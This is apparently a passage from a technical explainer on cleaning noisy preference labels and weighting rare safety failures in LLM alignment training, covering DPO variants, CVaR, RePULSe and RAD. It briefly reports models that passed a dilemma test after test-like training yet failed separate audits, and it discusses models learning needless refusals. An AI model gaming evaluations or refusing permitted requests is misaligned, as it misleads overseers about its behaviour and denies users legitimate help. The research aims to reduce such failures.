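A filter could spare the correct hard pairs if it could estimate how likely each contradicted label is to be a flip. The Bayes' rule calculation for the senator pair does this when the true reward gap is known, and it becomes simpler when written as odds. If the better response leads by d, a label that favors the worse one is either an honest choice or a flip. With a noise rate of ε, the odds of a flip are

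εσ(d) / [(1 − ε)σ(−d)] = e^d · ε/(1 − ε).

| Noise rate | Chance of a flip at d = 1 | d = 3 | d = 5 | Gap above which a flip is likelier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 17% | 60% | 4.6 |
| 10% | 23% | 69% | 94% | 2.2 |
| 30% | 54% | 90% | 98% | 0.85 |

The last column is log((1 − ε)/ε), the true gap at which a label that contradicts it is equally likely to be an honest choice or a flip. A label that contradicts a true gap of 3 is therefore probably an honest choice in a carefully checked dataset, but probably a flip in a carelessly labeled one.

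### When the model is wrong

But training again has only the model's own margin. Substituting it for d assumes that the model ranks the pair correctly, which rules out hard examples from the start.

We can extend the calculation slightly to allow for the model's mistakes. Suppose one response leads by 3, 10% of labels are flipped, and the model misranks some share of such pairs. Suppose also that a label contradicts the model.

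| Share of such pairs the model ranks wrongly | Chance that the label is a flip | Chance that the label favors the better response |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69% | 0% |
| 5% | 52% | 25% |
| 10% | 41% | 41% |
| 20% | 27% | 61% |
| 50% | 10% | 86% |

In this example, a label favors the worse response 13.8% of the time, counting both flips and honest mistakes. If the model's error rate on this kind of pair is above 13.8%, the label is more likely to be right than the model. That error rate can be far higher than the model's average.

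Suppose that in 100 pairs someone asks for a private address and refusing is better, but ten of the labels are flipped. The model has learned from helpfulness data to prefer complying by a margin of 3 on every pair, so it disagrees with the 90 correct labels and agrees with the 10 flipped ones. The odds rule therefore gives each correct label a 69% chance of being flipped and each flipped label a chance below 1%. If a developer removes every pair whose label has a chance above 50%, only the 10 mislabeled pairs remain. If the developer reverses the 90 correct labels instead of removing them, all 100 labels are wrong.

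Scaling down the updates is safer than removing or reversing labels. With FA-DPO's loss and a flip probability of 10%, a correct label has a gradient weight of 0.26 at a margin of −3, compared with 0.95 under DPO. Training still moves the model in the right direction, but more slowly. At a margin of −6, the weight is only 0.02, so a model that is very confident in the wrong response would hardly change.

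Luo and colleagues describe a more basic ambiguity in RW-DPO, their method that estimates each label's reliability. A model that treats every label as correct fits the data exactly as well as an opposite model that treats every label as wrong. RW-DPO chooses the first because it starts from an ordinary DPO fit and penalizes treating labels as wrong. But if flips depend on content, that starting fit can already be wrong, and RW-DPO then stays near it. For example, if labels are flipped exactly when the better response is the shorter one, every recorded label favors the longer response, and it is impossible to tell from the labels that annotators were supposed to judge something other than length.

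### What a single label can reveal

Even a perfect model couldn't find every flip from one label per pair. Luo and colleagues prove that if half of the labels are flips and the true gap d is known, the best possible rule still misclassifies a label with probability

1/(1 + e^|d|).

This equals the chance that an honest annotator chooses the worse response, because an honest mistake and a flipped label look the same in the data. The chance is 27% at a gap of 1, 12% at a gap of 2 and 4.7% at a gap of 3.

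The bound changes when fewer than half of the labels are flipped. A rule that flags nothing is wrong only on the flipped labels, a fraction ε of the total, so the minimum error is the smaller of ε and the expression above. With 10% of labels flipped, no rule makes fewer mistakes than flagging nothing until the gap exceeds 2.2.

Finding every flip in a large dataset is harder still. Luo and colleagues show that the reward gap needed on every pair grows with the logarithm of the number of pairs. For the 19,852 pairs in their UltraFeedback experiment, each pair would need a gap of about 10, at which an honest annotator would choose the worse response about once in 22,000 comparisons. Real datasets contain many closer pairs, but undetected flips on those pairs mainly distort the estimated size of the reward gaps, because the clear-cut pairs largely determine which response the model ranks higher.

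### How well detection works in practice

Researchers test a detection method by flipping some labels and checking which labels it flags. Precision is the share of flagged labels that were flipped, and recall is the share of flipped labels that the method flags. Flagging labels at random would give a precision equal to the noise rate.

| Method and data | Labels flipped | Flagged labels that are flips | Flips that the method flags |
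|---|---|---|---|
| Hölder-DPO, Golden HH | up to 40% | nearly all | nearly all |
| Hölder-DPO, movie reviews | 40% | 93% | about 55% |
| RW-DPO, simulated clear-cut flips | 5 to 10% | 91% | 95% |
| PLC-DPO, same simulation | 5 to 10% | 35% | 99% |
| RW-DPO, UltraFeedback | 10 to 30% | 24 to 50% | about 30% |
| GAPO, fifth of pairs with the lowest weights | 20% | 30% | 30% |

Fujisawa and colleagues train a model with Hölder-DPO, use it to estimate the noise rate, and flag that fraction of pairs as mislabeled, starting with the lowest margins. In the movie-review test, they estimated a noise rate of 24% when the true rate was 40%, so they flagged only the most obvious cases. Precision was high, but they missed nearly half of the flipped labels. A different setting raised the estimate to 41% and caught about 86% of the flips, at a precision of 83%. A developer who doesn't know the true rate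 can't tell which setting to use.

GAPO's weights give a much weaker signal. When 20% of all labels were flipped, Cho, Kim and Kim found that flips made up 30.1% of the pairs with the lowest weights and 16.9% of those with the highest. GAPO isn't designed to identify flips, and using it to do so by removing the lowest-weighted fifth of pairs would discard more than two correct labels for every flip.

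Most of the difference between these results probably comes from how clear-cut the pairs are. Golden HH is a curated version of HH-RLHF in which GPT-4's answers replaced poor ones and serve as the preferred responses. A model can learn to recognize GPT-4's style, and a flipped label then stands out because it marks the other style as preferred. In the movie-review test, Fujisawa and colleagues removed every pair whose two responses had nearly equal scores. UltraFeedback keeps many such pairs. The near-perfect result on Golden HH and RW-DPO's result on UltraFeedback both involved 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, so model size can't explain the difference, although the training settings did differ.

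Luo and colleagues provide a more controlled test. As they made the flips in their simulation more clear-cut, the share of flips that RW-DPO caught rose from 70% to 98%, and its precision rose from 83% to 94%. Their UltraFeedback figures may be slightly too pessimistic, because some of the labels they counted as correct were probably already wrong before they flipped any.

PLC-DPO's precision in the simulation is low partly because correct labels far outnumber flips, so flagging 15% of the correct labels produces more false alarms than real finds. It also subtracts the average margin before judging a pair. If the average margin is 1, a pair at 0.2 counts as some evidence of a flip even though the model agrees with its label. Cho, Ahn and Yun use ordinary DPO at the start of training because early margins are unreliable, and they caution that their weights aren't calibrated probabilities.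 They report that the method distinguishes flips from ties, which is hard to reconcile with Luo and colleagues' finding that its corrections on UltraFeedback match actual flips only as often as chance.

Estimates of the noise rate face the same difficulty as flags on single pairs. At the default setting, Hölder-DPO's estimate is

1 − mean(p) · mean(p²) / mean(p³),

where p = σ(m) is the probability that the trained model gives each recorded label. If all correct labels have the same p and all flips have p = 0, the formula returns exactly the share of flips. But suppose there are no flips, and p is 0.95 on half of the pairs and 0.5 on the other half, which are ties. The formula then gives a noise rate of 15%.

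Ties could account for part of the roughly 25% of HH-RLHF that Fujisawa and colleagues estimate is noise. Their reading of the flagged pairs suggests another cause. On prompts that a model should refuse, both responses often supplied the requested information, so reversing the label on those pairs wouldn't help.

### Asking more people

More labels on the same pair can settle whether it is hard or mislabeled when one label can't. They help because the true gap is unknown and each independent label is new evidence about it. If the gap were known, a second annotator's choice would carry no information about whether the first label was a flip.

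With a gap of 3 and a noise rate of 10%, as before, each label favors the better response 86.2% of the time. Each label for response A multiplies the odds that A is better by 0.862/0.138, or about 6.2, and each label for B divides them by the same number. Three labels for A multiply the odds by 244. The table starts from a model that prefers B.

| Labels | Chance that A is better if the model is wrong on 5% of such pairs | If it is wrong on 20% |
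|---|---|---|
| One for A | 25% | 61% |
| Three for A | 93% | 98% |
| Two for A, one for B | 25% | 61% |
| One for A, two for B | 1% | 4% |

Three unanimous labels are enough to outweigh the prediction of a model that is right 95% of the time. A two-to-one vote provides the same evidence as a single label, because two opposing labels cancel out. On its own, a majority vote of three would favor the worse response in 5% of these pairs, down from 14% with one label.

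Collecting two extra labels for every pair would triple the cost of annotation. If the model contradicts 20% of the labels, collecting them only for those pairs increases the number of labels by 40% instead of 200%. This misses the false labels that the model agrees with, so a developer should also relabel a random sample of the remaining pairs.

The calculation depends on annotators making independent mistakes. If a confident falsehood fools almost everyone, three unanimous labels are worth little more than one. An expert who errs on 2% of such pairs multiplies the odds by 49, which is less than three unanimous labels would if the annotators' mistakes were independent, but an expert who checks the facts is less likely to repeat the crowd's mistake. Experts can also record that both responses are bad, or that the disagreement is about values, which no number of forced choices would reveal.

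Repeated labels also help estimate how reliable a label is. RW-DPO can assign a label any reliability between 0 and 1, but Luo and colleagues note that one label isn't enough to estimate an intermediate value for a single pair. Estimating it requires either more labels on that pair or a further assumption, such as that an annotator is equally reliable on all pairs.

### A small trusted set

A developer can also check a few pairs carefully and use them to judge the rest. Kong, Xu and colleagues, in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, do this with about 50 trusted pairs. Their method, PerpCorrect, relies on perplexity, which is low for text that a model considers likely and high for text that it considers unlikely. It works as follows:

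1. Train a separate model with DPO on the trusted pairs.
2. For every other pair, subtract the log-perplexity of the rejected response from that of the chosen one. A large positive difference suggests a flip.
3. Fit two mirror-image bell curves to these differences, one for correct labels and one for flips.
4. Add the most clearly correct pairs to the training data, along with the most clearly flipped ones after reversing their labels. Retrain the separate model and repeat.
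5. Reverse every label beyond the point where the two curves cross, then train the final model on the result.

At the crossing point in the last step, a flip becomes the more likely explanation. If the curves have means of −μ and μ and a standard deviation of s, the odds of a flip at a difference of x are e^(2μx/s²) · ε/(1 − ε). This is the earlier odds rule with a rescaled perplexity difference in place of d, but the evidence now comes from the separate model, which learned first from labels that somebody had checked. Before that training, the differences formed a single bell curve around zero, and flips were indistinguishable from correct labels.

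When 40% of the labels in Golden HH were flipped, a Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters trained with DPO reached 53% accuracy. With PerpCorrect, it reached 81% using 10 trusted pairs, 95% using 50 and 96% using 200. The small number of pairs needed again suggests that the preferred responses in this dataset are easy to recognize. Kong and colleagues also tested a smaller model, Phi-2, on Golden HH and on OASST1, the set of multilingual conversations.

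| Labels flipped | Golden HH, DPO | Golden HH, PerpCorrect | OASST1, DPO | OASST1, PerpCorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 98% | 67% | 71% |
| 20% | 86% | 97% | 63% | 69% |
| 30% | 73% | 98% | 58% | 68% |
| 40% | 55% | 96% | 52% | 68% |

PerpCorrect helps on both datasets, but its accuracy on OASST1 stays near 70% even when few labels are flipped. The difficulty of the pairs seems to limit accuracy more than the number of flipped labels does. Fifty trusted pairs also can't cover every subject. If none of them concerns requests for private information, the separate model may be confidently wrong on those pairs, and the fourth step would then train it further on its own mistakes.

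Qu and colleagues try to do without trusted pairs, but first they show how clean data would help. Suppose people prefer A to B 95% of the time, and 20% of labels are flipped. The recorded labels then favor A only 77% of the time. Weighting the labels for A 5.7 times as heavily as those for B would restore the true preference. They prove that a weighting function tuned on clean data would, in ideal conditions, find the right ratio. Their method, PACMR-DPO, replaces the clean data with a consistency test, which rewards weights that keep the model's preference the same when a program rewords the prompt.

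A consistency test can detect a preference that depends on incidental wording, but not a stable mistake. For example, the model that prefers giving out private addresses would pass perfectly if it had that preference under every wording.

### Judging labels with other models

Models trained on other data offer a cheaper way to check labels. Yeh and Li tested a majority vote of six public reward models. They also tested a method that trained reward models on the dataset itself and removed the pairs with the lowest margins, and another that removed the pairs where GPT-4o, a single outside judge, disagreed with the label. The table compares the average scores after DPO training for all three methods.

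| Dataset | No cleaning | Reward models trained on the same data | GPT-4o | Six outside reward models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 6.33 | 6.11 | 7.29 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 3.89 | 4.19 | 4.25 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 6.48 | 6.93 | 8.48 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.53 | 5.66 | 6.83 |

The six outside models did best on every dataset, even though Yeh and Li chose the most favorable share of pairs to remove when testing the reward models trained on the same data. When GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers with those of a model trained on the original data, the six outside models again came first on three of the four datasets, but not on UltraFeedback. These results measure detection only indirectly, because nobody knows which labels in these datasets are false. The reward model that produced the scores may also favor the same kinds of answers as the six outside models.

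A model trained on separate data can also help to distinguish pairs that are hard but learnable from pairs that are mislabeled. This is the idea behind RHO-LOSS, a method for classification from Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*. It scores each example by its loss under the current model minus its loss under a second model, which has seen only held-out data. Training then uses the tenth of each large batch with the highest scores. Applied to preference pairs with the DPO loss, and with margins of 2 or −2, the score would look like this:

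| Pair | Loss, current model | Loss, held-out model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already learned | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Hard but learnable | 2.13 | 0.13 | 2.0 |
| Mislabeled | 2.13 | 2.13 | 0 |
| Correct, but of a kind missing from the held-out data | 2.13 | 2.13 | 0 |

Selective DPO uses only the middle column of losses, dropping the pairs with the highest held-out loss. It can avoid mislabeled pairs but has no way to skip pairs the model already knows.

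Mindermann and colleagues compared several ways of choosing training examples on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The figures are final accuracies on new photographs.

| Examples chosen for training | Original labels | 10% of labels corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 87% | 85% |
| Highest current loss | 90% | 28% |
| Lowest held-out loss | 60% | 62% |
| RHO-LOSS | 91% | 91% |

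Concentrating on the examples with the highest loss beat random selection when the labels were good, but failed badly when a tenth of them were bad. RHO-LOSS also beat random selection with good labels, and it avoided that failure with bad ones. The held-out model doesn't have to be very accurate. On a million clothing photographs from the web, a held-out model with 62% accuracy helped to train a model that reached 72%, compared with 70% for random selection.

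These tests used photographs, where corrupted labels are usually plain mistakes, so the results may be weaker on preference data with many near-ties. A bias shared by the training and held-out data is also a problem, because the biased labels would have a low held-out loss and look learnable.

The last row of the table of losses is the most worrying for safety, because a correct label on a rare kind of request gets the same score as a mislabeled pair. Mindermann and colleagues designed RHO-LOSS this way because rare examples contribute little to average accuracy. In a test where a few categories supplied most of the photographs, it chose somewhat fewer examples from the rare categories than random selection did. They warn that the method could neglect minority groups, and they suggest choosing held-out data that represent every group properly. For preference training, that would mean collecting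 many more trusted labels on rare, dangerous requests than their share of ordinary use would justify.

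## How should rare, serious safety failures be weighted?

Dangerous requests can matter a great deal even when they are too rare to have much effect on the average loss. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 preference pairs, of which 100 concern dangerous requests, and the model has a margin of −3 on those 100 and 2 on the rest. Raising the margin on the dangerous pairs to 2, so that the model ranks them correctly, would lower the average DPO loss from 0.130 to 0.127. Raising the margin on the ordinary pairs from 2 to 2.025 would lower the loss by about the same amount, but users wouldn't notice the change.

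Rare failures add up once many people use a model. At a rate of one in a million, a billion queries produce 1,000 failures. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans et al., 2025) uses this kind of arithmetic to argue that developers should work on rare failures directly.

### Training on the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome over the worst fraction α of cases. Suppose one model earns a reward of 8 on nine answers and −10 on a tenth, while another earns 6 on all ten. The first has the higher average reward, 6.2 against 6, but at α = 10% its CVaR is −10, while the second's is 6.

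For training, it helps to write CVaR as a maximum over a threshold η:

CVaR = max over η of { η − (1/α) · mean[max(η − reward, 0)] }.

For the first model at α = 20%, the best threshold is η = 8, which gives 8 − 5 × 1.8 = −1, the average of its two worst answers. Training on this objective multiplies the weight of each answer in the tail by 1/α and ignores the rest.

Training only on the worst answers is risky early on, because they may all be failures, leaving the model no successes to learn from. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts from a model already fine-tuned on good text. It trains on every answer at first, then steadily shrinks each batch until only the worst fraction α remains. The paper uses this schedule to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to continue film reviews positively and online comments without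 toxicity. The table gives average scores on the worst-scoring prompts, where higher is better.

| Task | GPT-2 before training | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −2.61 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Comments (Jigsaw) | 0.35 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| Comments (RealToxicityPrompts) | 1.66 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The tail in this test consists of difficult prompts, such as reviews that open with a complaint, so we can learn little from the scores about rare bad answers to ordinary prompts. The scoring is also crude. One review calls the film awful and breaks off at "The acting", and the risk-averse model continues "was fantastic and I loved". The scorer rewards this continuation for being positive, but reversing the reviewer's opinion doesn't obviously make the model safer.

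*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on how small α should be. Liu, Wu and colleagues applied Chaudhary and colleagues' method to a 70-million-parameter model at several values of α, then measured each trained model's average score over its worst 20% and worst 80% of outcomes.

| Trained on the worst | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Film reviews, worst 20% | Film reviews, worst 80% |
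|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 5.75 | 9.10 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |

Training on a narrow tail improved the worst cases on harmlessness without worsening results elsewhere. On film reviews, it seems to have worsened results on the broader measure, although those scores varied by about 0.25 between runs. The harmlessness score doesn't measure helpfulness, so a model that refused everything might do well on it.

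Liu and colleagues also trained a single model that takes α as an input, and it nearly matched models trained separately for each value. A medical service could then use a stricter setting than a creative-writing tool.

### Failures too rare to sample

CVaR training can only select from answers the model has produced. If a failure has a probability of one in a million, most training runs will contain few or no examples of it. Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same limitation. It directly lowers the probability of a bad output only after sampling it, so progress slows as failures become rarer.

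Zhao and colleagues' method, RePULSe, trains a second language model to produce bad outputs that the main model might also produce. The second model's target is to give each output y a probability proportional to

p(y) · e^(−βr(y)),

where p(y) is the output's probability under the main model, r(y) is its reward, and β sets how strongly the target favors low rewards. Suppose the main model gives a good answer with reward 5 in 99.9% of cases and a bad one with reward −5 in the other 0.1%. With β = 1, the target gives the bad answer a probability of 96%. RePULSe then lowers the main model's probability of the sampled bad outputs while continuing ordinary training for high reward. The ordinary training matters because the probability taken from one bad output has to go somewhere, and likelihood displacement can send it to another bad output.

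In a small demonstration, Zhao and colleagues had a model complete "This man is a" with at most two tokens (words or pieces of words), so they could calculate the exact probability of output from a list of mostly swear words. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced that probability quickly and then stalled, while RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level at nearly the same average reward.

RePULSe was also used to train models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. An output counted as bad if its reward fell below a strict cutoff. RePULSe achieved a better tradeoff between average reward and the rate of bad outputs, though for the smaller model only where that rate was low. In a test with ten prompts, it also seemed to make the models harder to attack with automatically generated prompt suffixes.

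RePULSe needs about twice as many samples per update as the baselines. Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many updates. It still did better than the baselines when training was close to convergence, but worse when training was further from it. A developer would also have to guard the second model, since its training makes it harmful. And a well-trained main model may fail so rarely at the start that the second model has little to learn from.

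### Limiting the whole distribution of harm

Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, trains a reward model on judgments of helpfulness and a separate cost model on judgments of harm. It then maximizes reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. Because the limit applies to the average, very safe answers can offset very harmful ones.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which aims for first-order stochastic dominance over the starting model. This means that if we sort each model's costs from lowest to highest, the trained model's cost should be lower at every rank. In training, RAD measures the reduction in cost at each rank, counts any increase as zero, and requires the average to reach a fixed amount, which Chittepu and colleagues set to 10.

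Counting negative gaps as zero weakens the requirement. Suppose the starting model's four answers have costs of −6, −2, 2 and 6, and the trained model's have costs of −20, −16, −12 and 20. The gaps are 14, 14, 14 and −14. RAD counts the last as zero, so its average is 42/4 = 10.5 and the trained model passes, even though its worst answer has become far more harmful. The model's average cost of −7 would fail the limit of −10 that Chittepu and colleagues set for Safe RLHF. With equal weight on every rank, RAD's requirement is never stricter than the corresponding limit on the average. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only if the negative gaps vanish, which they expect to happen near the end of training.

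RAD can therefore give extra protection against the worst answers only by weighting the ranks unequally. It can count only the highest costs, as CVaR does, or increase the weight exponentially with rank. Chittepu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with each weighting. They measured the share of safe answers with the same cost model used in training, and had GPT-4o-mini compare answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts not used in training.

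| Method | Safe answers | HarmBench: safer than Safe RLHF | Tie | Less safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55% | 11.5% | 20.4% | 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% |

With equal weights, RAD did no better than Safe RLHF, as the calculation suggests. The other two versions did somewhat better, but their advantage on HarmBench is uncertain because win rates there varied by 6 to 8 points between runs. The CVaR version had lower tail costs than Safe RLHF but a higher average cost, and its answers were less helpful according to the reward model. The exponential version was about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

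### Bad outputs and disputed labels

CVaR training, RePULSe and RAD all emphasize outputs that a reward or cost model scores as bad. These outputs look harmful, so the question is how strongly to discourage them. When training instead emphasizes preference pairs whose labels the model contradicts, nobody yet knows whether the model or the label is wrong.

A developer can therefore fit the cost model with a loss that discounts suspect labels, then use that cost model to train heavily against the worst outputs. But any mistakes left in the cost model matter more among the highest-cost answers than on average. Suppose 100 of 100,000 answers are truly harmful, and the cost model gives a high cost to all of them and to 1% of the harmless answers, which is 999 answers. Then 91% of the 1,099 high-cost answers are harmless, so training against them would mostly teach the model being trained to avoid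 harmless answers.

People can check this more easily than a whole dataset because they only need to read a sample from the tail. They should also sample answers with low costs, since a harmful answer that the cost model scores as safe never reaches the tail.

### When the worst cases are outliers

Label errors are more dangerous when training emphasizes the worst-fitting labels. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) minimizes the model's loss under the worst reweighting of the data within a set limit. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a version of DRO that caps the increase in any example's weight at a factor of 1/α. With α = 0.1, CVaR trains on the tenth of the data with the highest loss. If 5% of the labels are flipped and those are the hardest for a good model to fit, they make up half of that tenth.

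In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested two forms of distributionally robust optimization (DRO) on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether someone will reoffend. Both did worse than ordinary training, even for the worst-off demographic group, and their accuracy jumped up and down. The researchers then removed the 200 examples with the highest loss, retrained, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of about 5,000 examples. On the remaining data, DRO was accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ordinary training lost only a little accuracy, while both forms of DRO became much worse and unstable again.

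The paper's method, DORO, first drops the fraction ε of each batch with the highest losses, then applies DRO to the rest. In a batch of 100 examples with ε = 5% and α = 20%, the CVaR version drops the five examples with the highest losses and trains on the 19 with the next highest. The table gives accuracy for the worst-off group in each dataset.

| Training method | Reoffending (COMPAS) | Blond hair in photographs (CelebA) | Toxic comments (CivilComments) |
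|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.8% | 53.9% | 64.6% |
| CVaR | 68.2% | 66.4% | 63.9% |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1% | 72.2% | 68.0% |

DORO had the highest accuracy each time, although the uncertainty on the last two datasets was 2 to 4 points. On the toxic comments, DORO lowered average accuracy from 92.0% to 90.5%. Zhai and colleagues chose the settings using validation data that recorded each example's group, and found it very hard to choose well without that information.

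For rare safety failures, the order of the two steps is a problem. If a model is confidently wrong about a dangerous kind of request, the correct labels on those requests have some of the highest losses, so DORO drops them before the emphasis begins. The theory gives little protection here. Zhai and colleagues prove an upper bound on the worst-off group's loss, and the bound is never lower than

(3σ/α) · √(ε/(1 − ε)),

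where α is now the smallest group's share of the data and σ is a limit on the typical size of the loss. For a group with 25% of the data and ε = 0.5%, this is 0.85σ. For a group with 0.1% of the data and ε = 1%, it is about 300σ, which guarantees nothing useful.

Runtian Zhai returned to the subject four years later in *Contextures* (2025), which describes the results of reweighting and DRO as mixed and cites a large study in which reweighting did no better than ordinary training on most real datasets. He attributes this partly to outliers and partly to training dynamics. A model large enough to fit every example may do so whatever the weights, in which case reweighting would have little effect.

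### Emphasizing a group but not its outliers

A developer who can say in advance which prompts are dangerous has a better option. Li and colleagues extend their tilted loss to two levels. Within each group g, a tilt of τ combines the losses of single examples, and a second tilt of t then combines the groups:

R_g = (1/τ) log[ mean over g of e^(τ · loss) ]

total = (1/t) log[ sum over groups of (share of the data in g) · e^(t · R_g) ].

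A negative τ reduces the weight of outliers inside a group, and a positive t raises the weight of the group with the highest loss.

In a hypothetical set of 100 preference pairs, 96 are on ordinary prompts and four are on requests for private addresses. Of the ordinary pairs, 90 have correct labels and margins of 2, and six have flipped labels and margins of −4. Of the privacy pairs, three have correct labels that the model hasn't learned yet, with margins of −0.5, and one has a flipped label and a margin of −4. The table shows how much of the total gradient weight each kind of pair receives.

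| Loss | Ordinary, correct | Ordinary, flipped | Privacy, correct | Privacy, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 55% | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| Tilt of 1 on every pair | 3% | 82% | 1% | 14% |
| Tilt of −1 on every pair | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.2% |
| Two levels: τ = −1, t = 2 | 35% | 0.4% | 63% | 2% |

Emphasizing every high loss gives almost all the weight to flipped labels. Suppressing every high loss removes them but also leaves the privacy pairs with little influence. The two-level loss gives most of the weight to the three pairs the model needs to learn from.

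Li and colleagues tested the combination on HIV-1, a small biological dataset in which they made one class 20 times rarer than the other. They set the tilt to 50 between classes and −2 within each class. The figures are accuracy on the rare class.

| Method | Original labels | 30% of labels reshuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 50% | 24% |
| A robust loss | 50% | 32% |
| A form of DRO | 62% | 5% |
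| Focal loss | 81% | 57% |
| Two-level tilting | 84% | 78% |

DRO beat ordinary training with the original labels and fell far below it with the noisy ones, while two-level tilting lost only six points.

However, the method can fail badly if the model is confidently wrong about most of a group. For example, the model that prefers giving out private addresses by a margin of 3 contradicts 90 correct labels and agrees with 10 flipped ones. At τ = −1, every pair in the group has the same weight, so the correct labels outweigh the flipped ones by nine to one, and the tilt between groups pushes the model harder toward withholding addresses. At τ = −2, the value Li and colleagues used, the 10 flipped labels outweigh the 90 correct ones by more than two to one, and the tilt reinforces the model's mistake. A developer should therefore suppress outliers only gently in a group that the model may have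 misunderstood.

### What a robust filter removes

Pairs that a filter flags as outliers may have something else wrong with them. Fujisawa and colleagues used Hölder-DPO to flag about 25% of HH-RLHF, and in the flagged pairs, both responses to a harmful prompt often gave the requested information.

Emphasizing such a pair or reversing its label would not teach the model to refuse. Removing the pair avoids teaching a bad lesson, but it also removes a prompt that could be used to teach refusal. Suppose 10% of a dataset's prompts are harmful, and the filter removes 60% of the pairs with harmful prompts and 21% of the others. This removes 25% of the data and reduces the share of harmful prompts to about 5%.

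The filter is more useful here for finding prompts that need better data. A developer could sort the flagged pairs by topic, keep the harmful prompts, and add a good refusal to each as the preferred response.

### Adding costs to the odds

The odds rule estimates whether a label is more likely to be an honest choice or a flip, but it doesn't include what a mistake would cost. Let p be the chance that an outlying label is right, meaning that it favors the better response. Training should keep the label if

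p × (cost of missing it) > (1 − p) × (cost of learning it if it is wrong),

which is the same as requiring p to exceed

cost of learning / (cost of learning + cost of missing).

Suppose that giving out a politician's home address does ten times as much harm as needlessly refusing a question about the politician. Suppose also that needlessly refusing a question about how to kill a frozen computer process is five times as bad as needlessly answering it. These ratios are invented to illustrate how the threshold depends on whether the label is to refuse or to answer.

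| Request | Outlying label | Cost of missing it | Cost of learning it if wrong | Keep it if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician's address | Refuse | 10 | 1 | 9% |
| Politician's address | Comply | 1 | 10 | 91% |
| Frozen computer process | Refuse | 1 | 5 | 83% |
| Frozen computer process | Comply | 5 | 1 | 17% |

In the earlier calculation, p is 25% when one response leads by 3, 10% of labels are flipped, and the model misranks 5% of such pairs. In that case, training should keep an outlying "refuse" label on the address request and drop an outlying "comply" label. For the computer question, it should drop the outlying "refuse" label and keep the outlying "comply" label. A loss that depends only on the margin can't make this distinction.

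A wrong "refuse" label can teach a model to refuse other harmless questions, so training shouldn't keep every "refuse" label on anything that sounds dangerous. If learning to refuse one harmless question about addresses makes the model refuse 100 others, the harm from that label is closer to 100 needless refusals than to one, and the threshold for keeping it rises from 9% to 91%. A needless refusal can also be dangerous, for example when someone asks about a possible overdose.

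The rule can also entrench over-refusal. Suppose a model refuses harmless questions about medicine doses, while 900 of 1,000 labels on those questions correctly favor answering. If the developer has classed the topic as dangerous and judges each pair alone, the rule may drop the 900 correct labels because the model contradicts them, and keep the 100 false ones. The developer should instead consider how likely it is that so many labels on one topic are all wrong. If the annotators judged independently, that much agreement is strong evidence that the model is wrong. The developer can also check against trusted pairs that prefer an ordinary answer to a needless refusal, like those in Nemotron's safety data.

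Estimating how bad each mistake would be also helps decide which labels to recheck. With p at 25%, keeping the outlying "refuse" label on the address request has an expected loss of 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, while dropping the "comply" label has an expected loss of 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. A perfect check would remove either loss, so it is worth three times as much on the "refuse" label. But someone still has to decide how bad each mistake would be, and raters who see the same risk in an answer often disagree about how much it matters.

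### Does training on discovered failures generalize?

A high weight increases an example's influence on training, but it doesn't add any information. Giving one failure a weight of 100 has much the same effect as copying it 100 times, so the model may learn to avoid that failure without learning to avoid others like it.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic examined this problem in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), using older Claude models. Training a model on scenarios that resembled a test of fictional dilemmas improved its score on the test but not its behavior in separate audits. Training it to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas worked better. The model then hardly ever misbehaved on the test, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma. It also helped to train on stories about AI systems that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's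 statement of how Claude should act and why.

This suggests that a developer who finds a serious failure should first collect varied examples that explain or demonstrate the right behavior, and only then consider giving the failure a higher weight. The evidence that weighting alone generalizes is weaker. The versions of RAD that put more weight on the tail did slightly better than Safe RLHF on unfamiliar harmful prompts, and RePULSe seemed to resist attacks on prompts outside its training data. But both used small models, and the RePULSe test used only ten prompts.

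Developers can test generalization by holding some discovered failures out of training, then testing the model on those and on new requests of the same kind. This takes many tests when failures are rare. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 tests with no failures.

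## Does the same choice arise in reinforcement learning?

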